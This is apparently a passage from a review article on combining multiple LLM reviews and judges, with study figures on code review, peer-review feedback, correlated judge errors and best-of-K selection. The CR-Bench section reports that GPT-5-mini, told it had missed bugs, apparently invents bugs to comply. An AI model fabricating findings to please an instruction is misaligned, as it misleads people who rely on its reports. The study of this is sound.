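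Zeng and colleagues ran an existing review tool, PR-Review, up to ten times on each pull request, joined the reviews end to end, and asked a model to merge them into one better review. They say this last step keeps the valid points and discards the erroneous ones.

They measured the result with F1, which combines precision (P, the share of reported faults that are real) and recall (R, the share of real faults that the judge reports):

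F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A judge that correctly reports one of 100 faults and nothing else has a precision of 100%, a recall of 1% and an F1 of about 2%.

With ten reviews merged, Gemini-2.5-Flash's F1 rose from 15.25% to 21.91%, and its recall from 13.91% to 30.44%. The precision of the merged reviews follows from these two figures. Rearranging the formula gives

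P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 21.91 × 30.44 / (60.88 − 21.91) ≈ 17.1%.

A single review had a precision of 16.88%, so precision hardly changed. The table converts the percentages into approximate counts for the whole benchmark.

| Gemini-2.5-Flash on 1,000 pull requests | One review of each | Ten reviews of each, merged |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| Recall | 13.9% | 30.4% |
| F1 | 15.3% | 21.9% |
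| Known faults found | 132 | 289 |
| False alarms | 650 | 1,400 |

Merging more than doubled both the number of faults found and the number of false alarms. A programmer reading the merged reviews still has to go through almost five false alarms for every real fault, as with a single review. The whole gain in F1 came from finding more faults, although the aggregator was also meant to discard mistakes.

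The filtering may still have helped. Ten separate reviews of each request contain about 7,800 comments in total, while the merged reviews contain about 1,700. Some of the reduction comes from combining duplicates, but the aggregator probably also dropped many comments. If it had kept every distinct point, one-off false alarms would probably have accumulated faster than real faults, as in the previous section's threshold arithmetic, and precision would have fallen. Comparing the merged reviews with a list of all the distinct points would show how much the filter contributed.

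The larger number of comments does not fully explain the gain from merging. The merged reviews average about 1.7 comments per request. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 make about as many in a single review, but their recall is only about 25.5% and their precision about 14%. Choosing comments from ten reviews therefore worked better than taking a similar number from one review by either of these models.

Most of Gemini-2.5-Flash's improvement came from merging the first five reviews, which raised F1 to 20.48%. Merging five more added only 1.4 points. Five merged Flash reviews also scored higher than a single review by the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro (19.38%) and cost less, at 0.37 cents per pull request against 0.59. Merging five Pro reviews raised that model's F1 to 23.84%, the best result in the study. Two small open models, Qwen-2.5 7B and 32B, each gained about three points from merging ten reviews.

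In a single review, the newer model GPT-5 found 35.9% of the faults, more than Gemini-2.5-Flash found in ten merged reviews, but its precision was only 14.7%. Zeng and colleagues give no merged result for GPT-5.

### Why the false alarms survive

The benchmark's definition of a false alarm explains part of the low precision. A comment counts as false if it matches no fault on the list, even if it is a sensible remark that the human reviewers didn't make. Half of the pull requests also have no listed faults. On requests with listed faults, 30% to 44% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's comments matched a fault, against 17% overall.

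Zeng and colleagues also read 100 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's false alarms about what a program does, and sorted them by cause:

- In 48% of cases, the judge had ignored the surrounding code. In one, it warned that a line could fail if a variable was not a list-like object, although the same set of edits had created the variable as one.
- In 17%, it treated a large rewrite as a risk in itself.
- In 16%, it gave vague advice, such as telling the programmer to verify some new logic.
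- In 13%, it didn't know a convention of the project or the field.
- The remaining 6% had rarer causes.

False alarms caused by missing context or missing knowledge are likely to appear in every run, so they will tend to survive a filter based on agreement. Vague advice is easier to remove, since an aggregator can recognise it from the wording alone. A stricter instruction to the aggregator might cut some of the false alarms, but removing the largest group would require giving a model the relevant code and asking it to check.

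### One model's runs or several models' reviews

Zeng and colleagues also merged reviews by different models, which raised F1 as well. In their comparison of different models, 36 faults were found by every model, compared with 27 found in all five runs of one model. The number of faults a group shares depends heavily on how many each member finds, so a group that includes strong models can share more even if its members miss quite different faults. The higher count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one model disagrees with itself more than with other models.

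Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, measures how much reviews by different models overlap. For about two months, a software team sent its code to two to four models at a time, and a person then decided which findings were real. In 18 such reviews, the models together found 154 real defects, of which 87 (56.5%) were each found by only one model.

Stone reports that one provider covers 33.6% of the defects on average, two cover 57.1% and three cover 74.6%. These figures exaggerate the value of adding providers, because no model reviewed all the code and a provider is counted as missing every defect in a file its model never saw.

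Pairs of models that reviewed the same code allow a fairer estimate of how much a second review adds. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-max found 67 defects between them, 30 of which both found. Their separate totals therefore add up to 97 (67 + 30), an average of 48.5 each, so the second review added about 38% on average. For GPT-5.5 and Kimi k2.6, which shared 27 out of 76, the gain was about 48%. Both gains are substantial, but much smaller than the rise from 33.6% to 57.1%, which is a relative increase of about 70%.

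Stone recommends using different providers instead of repeating one model, but had no repeated runs for comparison. A second run of GPT-5.5 might have added nearly as much as a run of Qwen3.7-max, or hardly anything. The team's answer key is another weakness, because a Claude model drafted it and Claude models were among the reviewers. The key also can't include any defect that all the models missed.

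### More faults found, more false alarms

Another way to find more faults is to tell the judge that it has missed some. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. In one setup, the judge reviewed each request once. In the other, the judge was then told to go back over its review, look for bugs it had missed and improve its comments. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the comments into those that identified the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise (wrong, irrelevant or trivial comments).

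The second look found more bugs with both models tested. The table shows the estimated number of comments of each kind, calculated by combining the published percentages.

| Model and setup | Known bugs found (of 174) | Other valid suggestions | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 47 | about 1,060 | about 220 |
| GPT-5.2, told to look again | 57 | about 680 | about 380 |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 32 | about 650 | about 230 |
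| GPT-5-mini, told to look again | 48 | about 670 | about 790 |

Each extra bug found came with about 16 extra noisy comments for GPT-5.2 and about 35 for GPT-5-mini. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the smaller model makes up bugs because it has trouble disagreeing with an instruction that implies more exist.

Independent samples avoid that pressure because no prompt includes the claim that something is missing. In the merged reviews by Gemini-2.5-Flash, each extra fault found came with about five extra false alarms, even under a stricter definition that counts valid but unlisted suggestions as false. The comparison is loose because those pull requests contained more faults of more kinds, which makes it easier to find one. A proper test would use one judge for both methods, with the same number of calls and the same pull requests.

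Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, combined repeated reviews with a separate filter. They built their system for the online service of a company with nearly 400 million daily users, and tested it on 45 past changes that had caused financial losses. It filters comments at three stages:

1. Up to three reviewers, each a separate model call, comment on the change. They rate every comment from 1 to 7 for whether it is more than a nitpick, whether the problem is real, and how serious it is. The system drops comments that score 4 or less on either of the first two questions, and keeps the five most serious of the rest.
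2. A meta-reviewer merges comments that several reviewers made and removes those that only one made.
3. A validator goes back to the code, rates the merged comments again and drops the weak ones.

Llama 3.1 405B filled every role for the results in the table. The reviewers saw the edited lines together with earlier code that affects the same variables. The false-alarm rate is an average over the 45 changes, and the combined index is calculated like F1, with 100 minus the false-alarm rate in place of precision.

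| Setup | Costly faults found (of 45) | False-alarm rate | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 12 | 83% | 20.6 |
| Three reviewers | 14 | 88% | 17.5 |
| One reviewer and validator | 5 | 69% | 16.3 |
| Three reviewers and validator | 9 | 75% | 22.1 |

Three reviewers found two more faults than one but had a higher false-alarm rate. Adding a validator lowered that rate but also discarded five of the 14 faults. Three reviewers with a validator have the best index in this table, yet they found fewer faults than one reviewer without a validator. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the company weighs missed faults against programmers' time. Lu and colleagues found in interviews that programmers put catching critical bugs first, but that false alarms quickly damaged their trust.

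The rise in both columns is odd, because requiring two of the three reviewers to agree should have removed many of the faults found and even more of the false alarms. Instead, the number of faults found rose with all four ways of presenting the code. Perhaps most of the faults the model could find were easy ones, or the meta-reviewer, itself a model call, did not apply the rule strictly. The false-alarm rate may also have risen because fewer changes went without comments when there were three reviewers, and a change without comments appears to count as zero.

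With only 45 cases, a difference of two faults could easily be luck. The definition of a false alarm is very strict, since it includes any comment about something other than the recorded fault.

The choice of validator made a larger difference. When the smaller Llama 3.1 70B reviewed the code and the 405B model validated the comments, the system found eight faults with a false-alarm rate of 56%, and its index rose to 25.4. It found one fault when the roles were reversed. This supports making the stronger model the validator when a developer can use it for only one of the two jobs.

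### Parallel passes in a commercial reviewer

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, sold a code reviewer called Bugbot that used several of these steps. Kaplan (2026), in *Building a better Bugbot*, describes the version launched in July 2025. It made eight parallel passes over each pull request, grouped reports of similar bugs, and dropped any bug that only one pass had found. It then merged each remaining group into one description and removed unwanted categories, such as compiler warnings. Finally, a validator model looked for false alarms.

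Each pass received the edits in a different random order, so the model reasoned differently each time and the passes were less alike than plain repeated samples.

Kaplan calls the filter "majority voting", but as described it requires only two of eight votes. That threshold is low enough to keep many reports of subtle bugs that a five-vote majority would remove.

According to Kaplan, the parallel passes with voting were one of the most effective early improvements. The evidence was the opinion of Cursor's own engineers, because the company did not yet have a way to measure quality. It later tracked the resolution rate, the share of reported bugs that the programmer has fixed by the time the edits go into the main program. A language model decides which bugs count as fixed.

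Between July 2025 and January 2026, the resolution rate rose from 52% to over 70%, and the number of bugs reported per run rose from 0.4 to 0.7. The number of fixed bugs per run therefore rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, while the number of reports that programmers left unresolved stayed at about 0.2. In the merged reviews by Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, real faults and false alarms both increased.

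But the first version already used voting, so voting can't explain this improvement. The largest gains came when Cursor replaced the fixed sequence of passes with an agent that could call tools and decide where to look more closely. The agent could fetch surrounding code as needed, and missing context was the main cause of false alarms in Zeng and colleagues' sample. Kaplan adds that the agent reported too little at first, so Cursor rewrote its prompts to encourage it to report more.

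*Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* (Zhao) reports a resolution rate of 78% on public projects, against 31% to 63% for five competing products. These figures are Cursor's own count, which treats unresolved reports as false alarms. But a programmer may leave a real bug for later, or accept a harmless suggestion to avoid an argument. The rate doesn't count bugs that the product missed, so it resembles precision more than F1.

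### Feedback to peer reviewers at ICLR 2025

In scientific peer review, the largest experiment used AI to improve human-written reviews. It took place at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference that received more than 11,000 papers, with about four reviews each. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system that read each selected review and suggested changes to the reviewer, who could ignore them. The papers' authors never saw the suggestions.

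The system looked for three kinds of problem: vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It did not propose new criticisms of the paper. Every step used Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

1. Two "actors", which are separate model calls, each read the paper and the review and listed comments that needed work, with advice on each.
2. An aggregator merged the two lists.
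3. A critic checked that the advice was accurate and clear, and removed anything superficial or nitpicking.
4. A formatter set out each piece of advice next to the comment it concerned.
5. Four automatic tests checked the result. If it failed any of them, the system started again from the first step, and after a second failure it sent nothing.

Thakkar and colleagues used two actors to make the feedback more diverse. An aggregator that dropped every comment raised by only one actor would lose the diversity that the second actor was meant to add. It therefore has to merge similar comments and then judge whether a comment from only one actor is essential enough to keep. The critic also filters comments by content, using examples of nitpicking in its instructions, so a useful point from one actor may be kept.

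The four tests, which also relied on language models, checked that the feedback made constructive suggestions, addressed the reviewer, did more than repeat the review, and followed the required format. More than 96% of the feedback passed. None of the tests checked whether the advice was right about the paper, so a confident but mistaken statement that "Section 4 already answers this" could pass all four. The critic was the only safeguard against such errors, and it was another call to the same model that had produced the advice.

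Before the reviews came in, Thakkar and colleagues randomly assigned each paper to have feedback on all, half or none of its reviews. This selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as controls. The system sent feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews, usually three or four suggestions each. It classified 2,692 as needing none, and withheld feedback on the other 829 because it failed the tests twice. Processing each review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents.

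Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the controls. The two groups are not quite alike, because the first leaves out the 3,521 selected reviews that received no feedback, many of which were already good. But even if none of those had been revised, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, still 13 points above the controls.

Reviews grew by an average of 21 words among all reviewers selected for feedback and 7 words among the controls, so the randomised comparison supports an effect of 14 words. The headline figure of 80 words is the average increase among reviewers who revised after feedback. It overstates the effect because these reviewers chose to revise, and those who submitted early were more likely to do so.

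Thakkar and colleagues counted 12,222 suggestions that reviewers took up. The system sent roughly 57,000 to 76,000 suggestions, at three or four per review, so reviewers acted on about one in five. Researchers who did not know which reviews had been revised rated the revised ones as clearer and more informative than the originals. Reviewers selected for feedback also wrote longer replies in the discussion with authors and were more likely to change their scores.

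The controls received no message, so some of the extra revisions might have followed any message that brought reviewers back to their text. Sending the controls a reminder without advice would have helped to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of being contacted. The blinded ratings suggest that the revisions were real improvements, but they don't show whether the advice caused them.

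The trial tested the whole system, so it doesn't show what the aggregation step contributed. Every review that received feedback had gone through two actors, an aggregator, a critic, a formatter and the tests. Thakkar and colleagues report that in earlier trials a single model call could not both write good feedback and format it correctly. That is a reason to split up the work, but one actor followed by a critic and a formatter would also split it up. To measure what pooling adds, a future conference could randomly give some reviewers feedback from one actor and others feedback from two, with the remaining steps unchanged.

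## Errors that all the samples or judges share

Agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose nine judges are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and all nine give the same verdict. If their errors are independent, the odds that the verdict is right are (0.7/0.3)⁹, or about 2,000 to 1. But if they all make the same errors because they picked up the same misconceptions from similar training data, the other eight verdicts add nothing to the first, and the odds stay at 7 to 3. Real panels fall somewhere in between, and several studies from 2026 measured where.

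### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models as judges. They came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the likelier of two explanations for an event. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct.

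On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For nine judges, the effective-vote formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes from nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
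| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

The prediction comes from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own tendency to confuse certain labels but votes independently. The simulation also allows for some items being harder than others, measuring difficulty by how much humans disagree. On MNLI, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

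All nine judges were right on 290 of the MNLI items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on less than one item. On 29 of the 51 items, they also chose the same wrong label. Unanimous verdicts were therefore right 90.9% of the time (290 out of 319), compared with about 99.98% if errors were independent. Verdicts with any dissent were right only 63.1% of the time, so dissent is a sensible way to choose which items to check first, but unanimity is a poor reason to leave the others unchecked.

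Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with a narrow human majority. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Nine votes is also too high a standard. Kohli estimates that ten random human labels per item would count as only 4.0 to 5.8 votes on these datasets, because people make mistakes on contested items too. The estimate treats people as independent on any given item, so it is closer than nine to what a panel without shared habits could achieve.

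Using judges from different companies helped surprisingly little. The correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Having the judges reason before answering made their errors more alike, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

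Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy with better weighting. One method infers each judge's error habits from the pattern of agreement among judges, and another uses the correct labels to give accurate judges more weight. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

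### What the effective number counts

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement with 32 judges from ten companies, most of them newer, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On the same three datasets, the 32 judges were worth 2.0, 2.2 and 2.0 votes. The formula implies average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's panel. Newer judges may therefore make more similar errors than older ones, but part of the rise could be because the larger panel includes up to five models from one company.

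Li and colleagues argue that a panel's effective size depends on what the panel is supposed to estimate. Suppose 60% of people choose one label for an item, 30% a second and 10% a third. If the target is the majority label, a judge that picks the second label and one that picks the third are both wrong. Their errors are in different directions if the target is the spread of human opinion, so pooling the two judges partly cancels those errors.

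| What the 32 judges are equivalent to | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes on the majority label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Random people who estimate the spread of opinion equally well | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Random people whose errors are equally varied | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The middle row gives the number of random people who would be as accurate as the panel. If m people label each item, the squared error of the resulting frequencies is J/m, where J depends on how divided people are. Setting this equal to the panel's squared error, E, gives m = J/E. The bottom row measures how varied the judges' errors are, but not how large. In a constructed example with four judges, a change that made the errors 14% more varied also made the squared error 25% larger, so a developer who picks judges for variety alone could end up with a less accurate panel.

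Adding more judges like these to the panel of 32 would help very little. On the measure in the middle row, the panel already reached 94% to 96% of the value projected for an unlimited number of similar judges.

Choosing judges for varied errors as well as accuracy helped more. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and looked at every panel they could make by replacing one or two of them. Among the panels that were more accurate than the original, they chose the one with the most varied errors. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and the measure of variety by 25% to 56% in all eight cases (two panel sizes on four datasets, the fourth being a set of possibly toxic comments). The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, while the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Several of the top judges were evidently near-duplicates,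 so replacing one with a weaker judge that made different errors improved the panel.

They chose and tested these panels on the same items. With 3,645 possible panels of five and 6,475 of seven, some would look better by luck, and a gain of 0.1 points is one item in 1,000. The selection also needs human labels, which a developer reviewing a new kind of work may not have.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

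No calculation on the judges' scores, including averaging, can remove an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab prove this in a few lines.

Let q(a) be the true quality of answer a, and eⱼ(a) the error of judge j, so that the judge's score is

rⱼ(a) = q(a) + eⱼ(a).

Now take any function h(a) that averages zero over the possible answers, and define a different quality and different errors:

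q′(a) = q(a) + h(a), e′ⱼ(a) = eⱼ(a) − h(a).

The sum q′(a) + e′ⱼ(a) still equals rⱼ(a) because h cancels. Each judge's scores are therefore the same under both accounts, and so are the averages and the disagreement between judges.

In the table, three judges give answer A the scores 5, 6 and 7, and answer B the scores 7, 8 and 9.

| What the judges share | True quality of A | True quality of B |
|---|---|---|
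| No shared error | 6 | 8 |
| They underrate A by 1 and overrate B by 1 | 7 | 7 |
| They underrate A by 2 and overrate B by 2 | 8 | 6 |

Every row fits the scores equally well. In the last row, B is the worse answer even though all three judges score it higher, perhaps because it is longer and they all overrate long answers. An error that added two points to every answer would distort the grades but not the ranking, so shared errors can affect a choice between answers only when they vary from one answer to the next.

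Developers often look for shared errors by treating a stronger judge's scores as the truth, but that judge also makes errors. Subtracting its score from the other judges' scores puts its errors into every difference, where they look exactly like an error the whole panel shares. Afrin and Shihab show that two reference scores with unrelated errors would solve the problem, because the errors of one would not appear in the differences from the other. Such references are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out models as references, the rank correlation between them was 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where the two tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

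### Picking the best-scoring of K candidates

Many systems generate several answers and keep the one with the highest pooled score. A high score can mean that an answer is good or that the judges overrate it, and the more candidates there are, the more overrated the top-scoring one tends to be. If 32 essays are equally good and every judge rewards length, the system will return the longest essay.

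Afrin and Shihab put a limit on this effect. Let zₖ be the error in the pooled score of candidate k, and assume that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. For any positive λ,

E[max zₖ] ≤ (1/λ) log Σ E[exp(λzₖ)] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

The first step holds because the largest of K positive terms cannot exceed their sum. The second uses the assumption about large errors. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives

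expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K),

plus any error that is the same for all the candidates. The chosen answer can be worse than the best candidate by up to twice this amount on average, since the system may have overrated the one and underrated the other.

The limit grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 4 candidates to 16 raises it by 41%, and another 41% rise takes 256 candidates. But the limit keeps growing as candidates are added, and extra judges can lower it only so far. For four judges whose errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, v is 0.625, and the limit with 32 candidates is 2.08 points. An unlimited number of such judges would reduce v only to 0.5 and the limit to 1.86.

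These figures are upper limits, and typical losses are much smaller. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12%.

Afrin and Shihab also had five real judges score 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing by the judges' average score found a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and choosing by the single judge that had done best on separate data found one for 7.5%. That difference could be due to chance, but the single judge's scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers significantly more than the average scores did. Four other ways of combining the scores found no more correct answers than the plain average. The model that wrote the answers got only about 3% right, so the test has little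 power to separate the methods.

### Panels against the best single judge

Verga and colleagues made an influential argument for panels in 2024. They reported that a panel of small, varied models did better than a single large judge on six datasets. Kohli replies that they compared the panel with the average individual judge, which is easier to beat than the best one.

When judges' scores are averaged, the squared error of the mean is never larger than the average of the judges' own squared errors. If two judges overrate an essay by 2 and 4 points, their mean is 3 points too high, with a squared error of 9. Their own squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The mean is therefore more accurate than the average judge, but less accurate than the first judge alone.

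It is hard to know which judge to use. Kohli identified the best judge using the correct labels for the test items, which a developer doesn't have. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest judge of whether a summary stuck to its source and one of the weakest judges of whether it was complete. On one task, the correlation with human judgments was 0.58 for the plain average of all the judges, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.65 for a weighted jury. A jury chosen separately for each item did better than all three, so panels can beat the best judge when the system has a reliable way to determine which judges to trust on which items.

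Other results from 2026 are less favourable to juries. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The comparison used nine sets of human-rated work, including student essays and chatbot replies. The paper also tested juries that took the median verdict of the three language models and one decision model. No jury was significantly more accurate than its best member. This held whether the language models judged one criterion at a time or a whole list, and also when they used more reasoning or were replaced by more expensive versions.

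The errors overlapped most where the judges were most confident. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the 84 most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, with three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. For the other decision model, the rate was 86.5% against an expected 48%. Human raters had disagreed about most of the items where Jev made these errors, so some of the verdicts may be defensible.

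Some of the shared error may come from the instructions. On a set of essays by English learners, 36% of the human labels were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of the ratings from Jev or any of the three language models. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' written criteria left out. If so, every judge that reads those criteria will be too harsh, and taking a median or another sample won't help. They add that rounding raised nearly half of the human labels, which had fallen exactly between two levels.

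A judge can also make the same errors as the model it is assessing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to mark other models' answers and found that a judge tended to overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own family. If both models have learned the same wrong date, the judge will mark it as correct.

### Where wrong answers scatter

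Combining models works much better when they solve problems than when they judge answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 answers to each of 30 competition maths problems. The model's most common answer was right on 36.7% of the problems, and choosing by its own scores gave the right answer on 30.0%. The answer that four models from different companies agreed on was right on 56.7%, the highest possible figure because the other problems had no correct answer among the 12. In another test, one answer from each of four models beat 32 samples from one. Liu reports that the advantage remained when the models were equally accurate, so it doesn't come only from adding better solvers.

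The size of the advantage depends on how many ways there are to be wrong. Liu gives the chance that all M models agree on the same wrong answer as

sᴹ × (chance that all M are wrong),

where s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. On competition maths, a wrong answer can be any number, and the four models never all gave the same one. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, they did so on 14.3% of the questions. A pass-or-fail verdict has only one wrong answer, so s equals 1 and every mistaken judge votes for the same thing.

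In written critiques, the faults that judges invent can scatter over many different claims, but judges that miss a real fault all leave out the same thing. Using several models should therefore do more to remove false points than to show that a piece of work has no remaining faults.

### Removing contradictions between preferences

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, reports a case in which small judges outperformed a large one. Judges that compare answers in pairs often produce loops, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In one test, GPT-4o compared ten answers to each programming problem, and 64% of its sets of preferences contained such a loop.

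The PGED method adds up the preferences of several judges and then removes the fewest votes needed to break every loop. If three judges all prefer A to B and B to C, but two of them also prefer C to A, PGED drops those two votes and leaves the order A, B, C. Breaking the loop anywhere else would mean dropping three votes.

Three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters used this method to choose among ten answers written by the much larger Qwen2-72B. Their average score over five tests was 57.0, while Qwen2-72B scored 53.1 when it judged alone. Breaking the loops in Qwen2-72B's own judgments raised its score to 55.0, which reduces the panel's lead to about two points. Qwen2-72B was also choosing among its own answers, which models did badly in Liu's experiment.

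Hu and colleagues prove that PGED recovers the true order with high probability if each judge reverses each true preference independently, with a chance below one half. Shared errors break that assumption. If all three judges prefer longer answers, they will rank the answers by length without contradicting themselves, so there will be no loop for PGED to remove and the bias will remain.

### Changing the surface to expose a bias

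Altering the work can provide the outside evidence that scores lack. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) makes copies of some items, changing their formatting, length or order but ideally not their quality. The same judges score both versions. If the quality is the same, any consistent change in the scores must come from these surface differences.

It uses the changes in two ways:

- It finds the combinations of judges' scores that moved most when the surface changed, and shrinks those combinations in every item's scores.
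- It gives each judge a weight, choosing weights that make the pooled score vary a lot between different items and little between two versions of the same item.

If padding an essay raises one judge's score by 2 points and another's by 0.2, the second judge will usually get more weight. But if it raises both scores equally, reweighting can't help, and the method has to shrink what the two scores have in common. This risks discarding information about real quality, which also moves both scores together. Shin and Sala tune the strength of the shrinkage on a separate set of items with known answers.

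In tests on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small models, VoirDire beat every other method of combining scores on 11 datasets. With 32 altered pairs for each kind of change, it reduced the average error on rating tasks by 7.4% compared with the best rival on each dataset. On tasks with two possible answers, it raised accuracy by 2.2 points. The largest reduction in error was 27%, on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. The main tables don't include the best single judge, so they don't show whether the corrected panel would beat it.

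The correction also worked on changes it was not calibrated on. In one experiment, Shin and Sala calibrated the method on three kinds of decorative formatting, such as icons, and tested it on answers with added references, some of them invented. The improvement was 91% to 103% of what calibrating on references would have given, so judges may respond to several kinds of polish in much the same way.

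The method can find only biases that someone can trigger without changing the quality of the work, such as biases about length, formatting and order. It can't expose a false belief about history that every judge holds, because adding or correcting a false statement changes how good the essay is.

### Repeated samples of one judge

Repeated samples of one judge share its training, prompt and blind spots, so their errors should be more alike than those of different models. Direct measurements support this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* sampled judges repeatedly at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading comparisons, and estimated how strongly the errors of different samples were correlated. The table shows the effective-vote formula applied to these correlations and to those from the panels of different models.

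| Panel | Correlation between errors | Worth of five votes | Worth of unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples of one Qwen3 judge | 0.94–0.97 | about 1.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Repeated samples of one MiniMax judge | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Different models (Kohli) | 0.33–0.39 | 2.0–2.2 | 2.6–3.0 |
| Different models (Li and colleagues) | 0.43–0.49 | 1.7–1.8 | 2.0–2.3 |

The comparison is loose because the panels of different models judged other datasets. But the gap between the first two rows and the last two is wide, and it fits the *MÖVE* benchmark's rough estimate that unlimited runs of one judge are worth only slightly more than one judge from a mixed panel.

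For the smallest Qwen3 judge, accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Accuracy predicted by assuming independent votes was typically off by about eight percentage points on this test, while predictions that used the measured correlation were off by less than one. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent.

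Other judges gain a little more from repetition. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) raised one judge's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5% by averaging up to 16 runs. Most of the gain came from the early runs. In a replay of stored outputs, *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) found that five calls to one judge did worse than five calls to judges whose errors were less related.

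Consistency between runs can make a judge look far better than it is. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 answers twice and gave each answer the same score both times. The usual reliability coefficient was therefore 1.000, as it would have been for any judge that repeated its scores, however bad they were. Rewording the judge's instructions is a more informative test, because a judge that repeats its scores with one wording may give different scores with another.

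Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a formula for dividing a budget between these options. If each item gets scores from n_m models, with n_p wordings of the prompt and n_r runs of each combination, the error variance that affects the ranking of items is

V_prompt/n_p + V_model/n_m + V_both/(n_p n_m) + V_run/(n_p n_m n_r).

V_prompt and V_model measure how much changing the wording or the model reorders the items, V_both covers effects specific to one pairing of wording and model, and V_run is the noise between runs. Extra runs shrink only the V_run term. Kishore applies the formula to invented scores for 120 requests written by learners of English. Five runs of one model with one prompt raise the reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two models and two prompts raise it to 0.88. The sizes of these gains depend on the variances Kishore chose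 for the data, so they illustrate the formula but are not evidence about real judges.

In the same data, Kishore made every model reward length more than the human raters did. The pooled scores still correlated at 0.88 with the human average and passed the usual agreement checks. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between the AI and human scores with the length of each text.

Changing the prompt may also help real judges less than the formula suggests, because their errors stay related. Li and colleagues reordered the answer options for one judge at a time. This changed some of that judge's answers, but in 86 of 91 comparisons its errors stayed closer to the other judges' errors than they would have if the same number of answers had changed at random.

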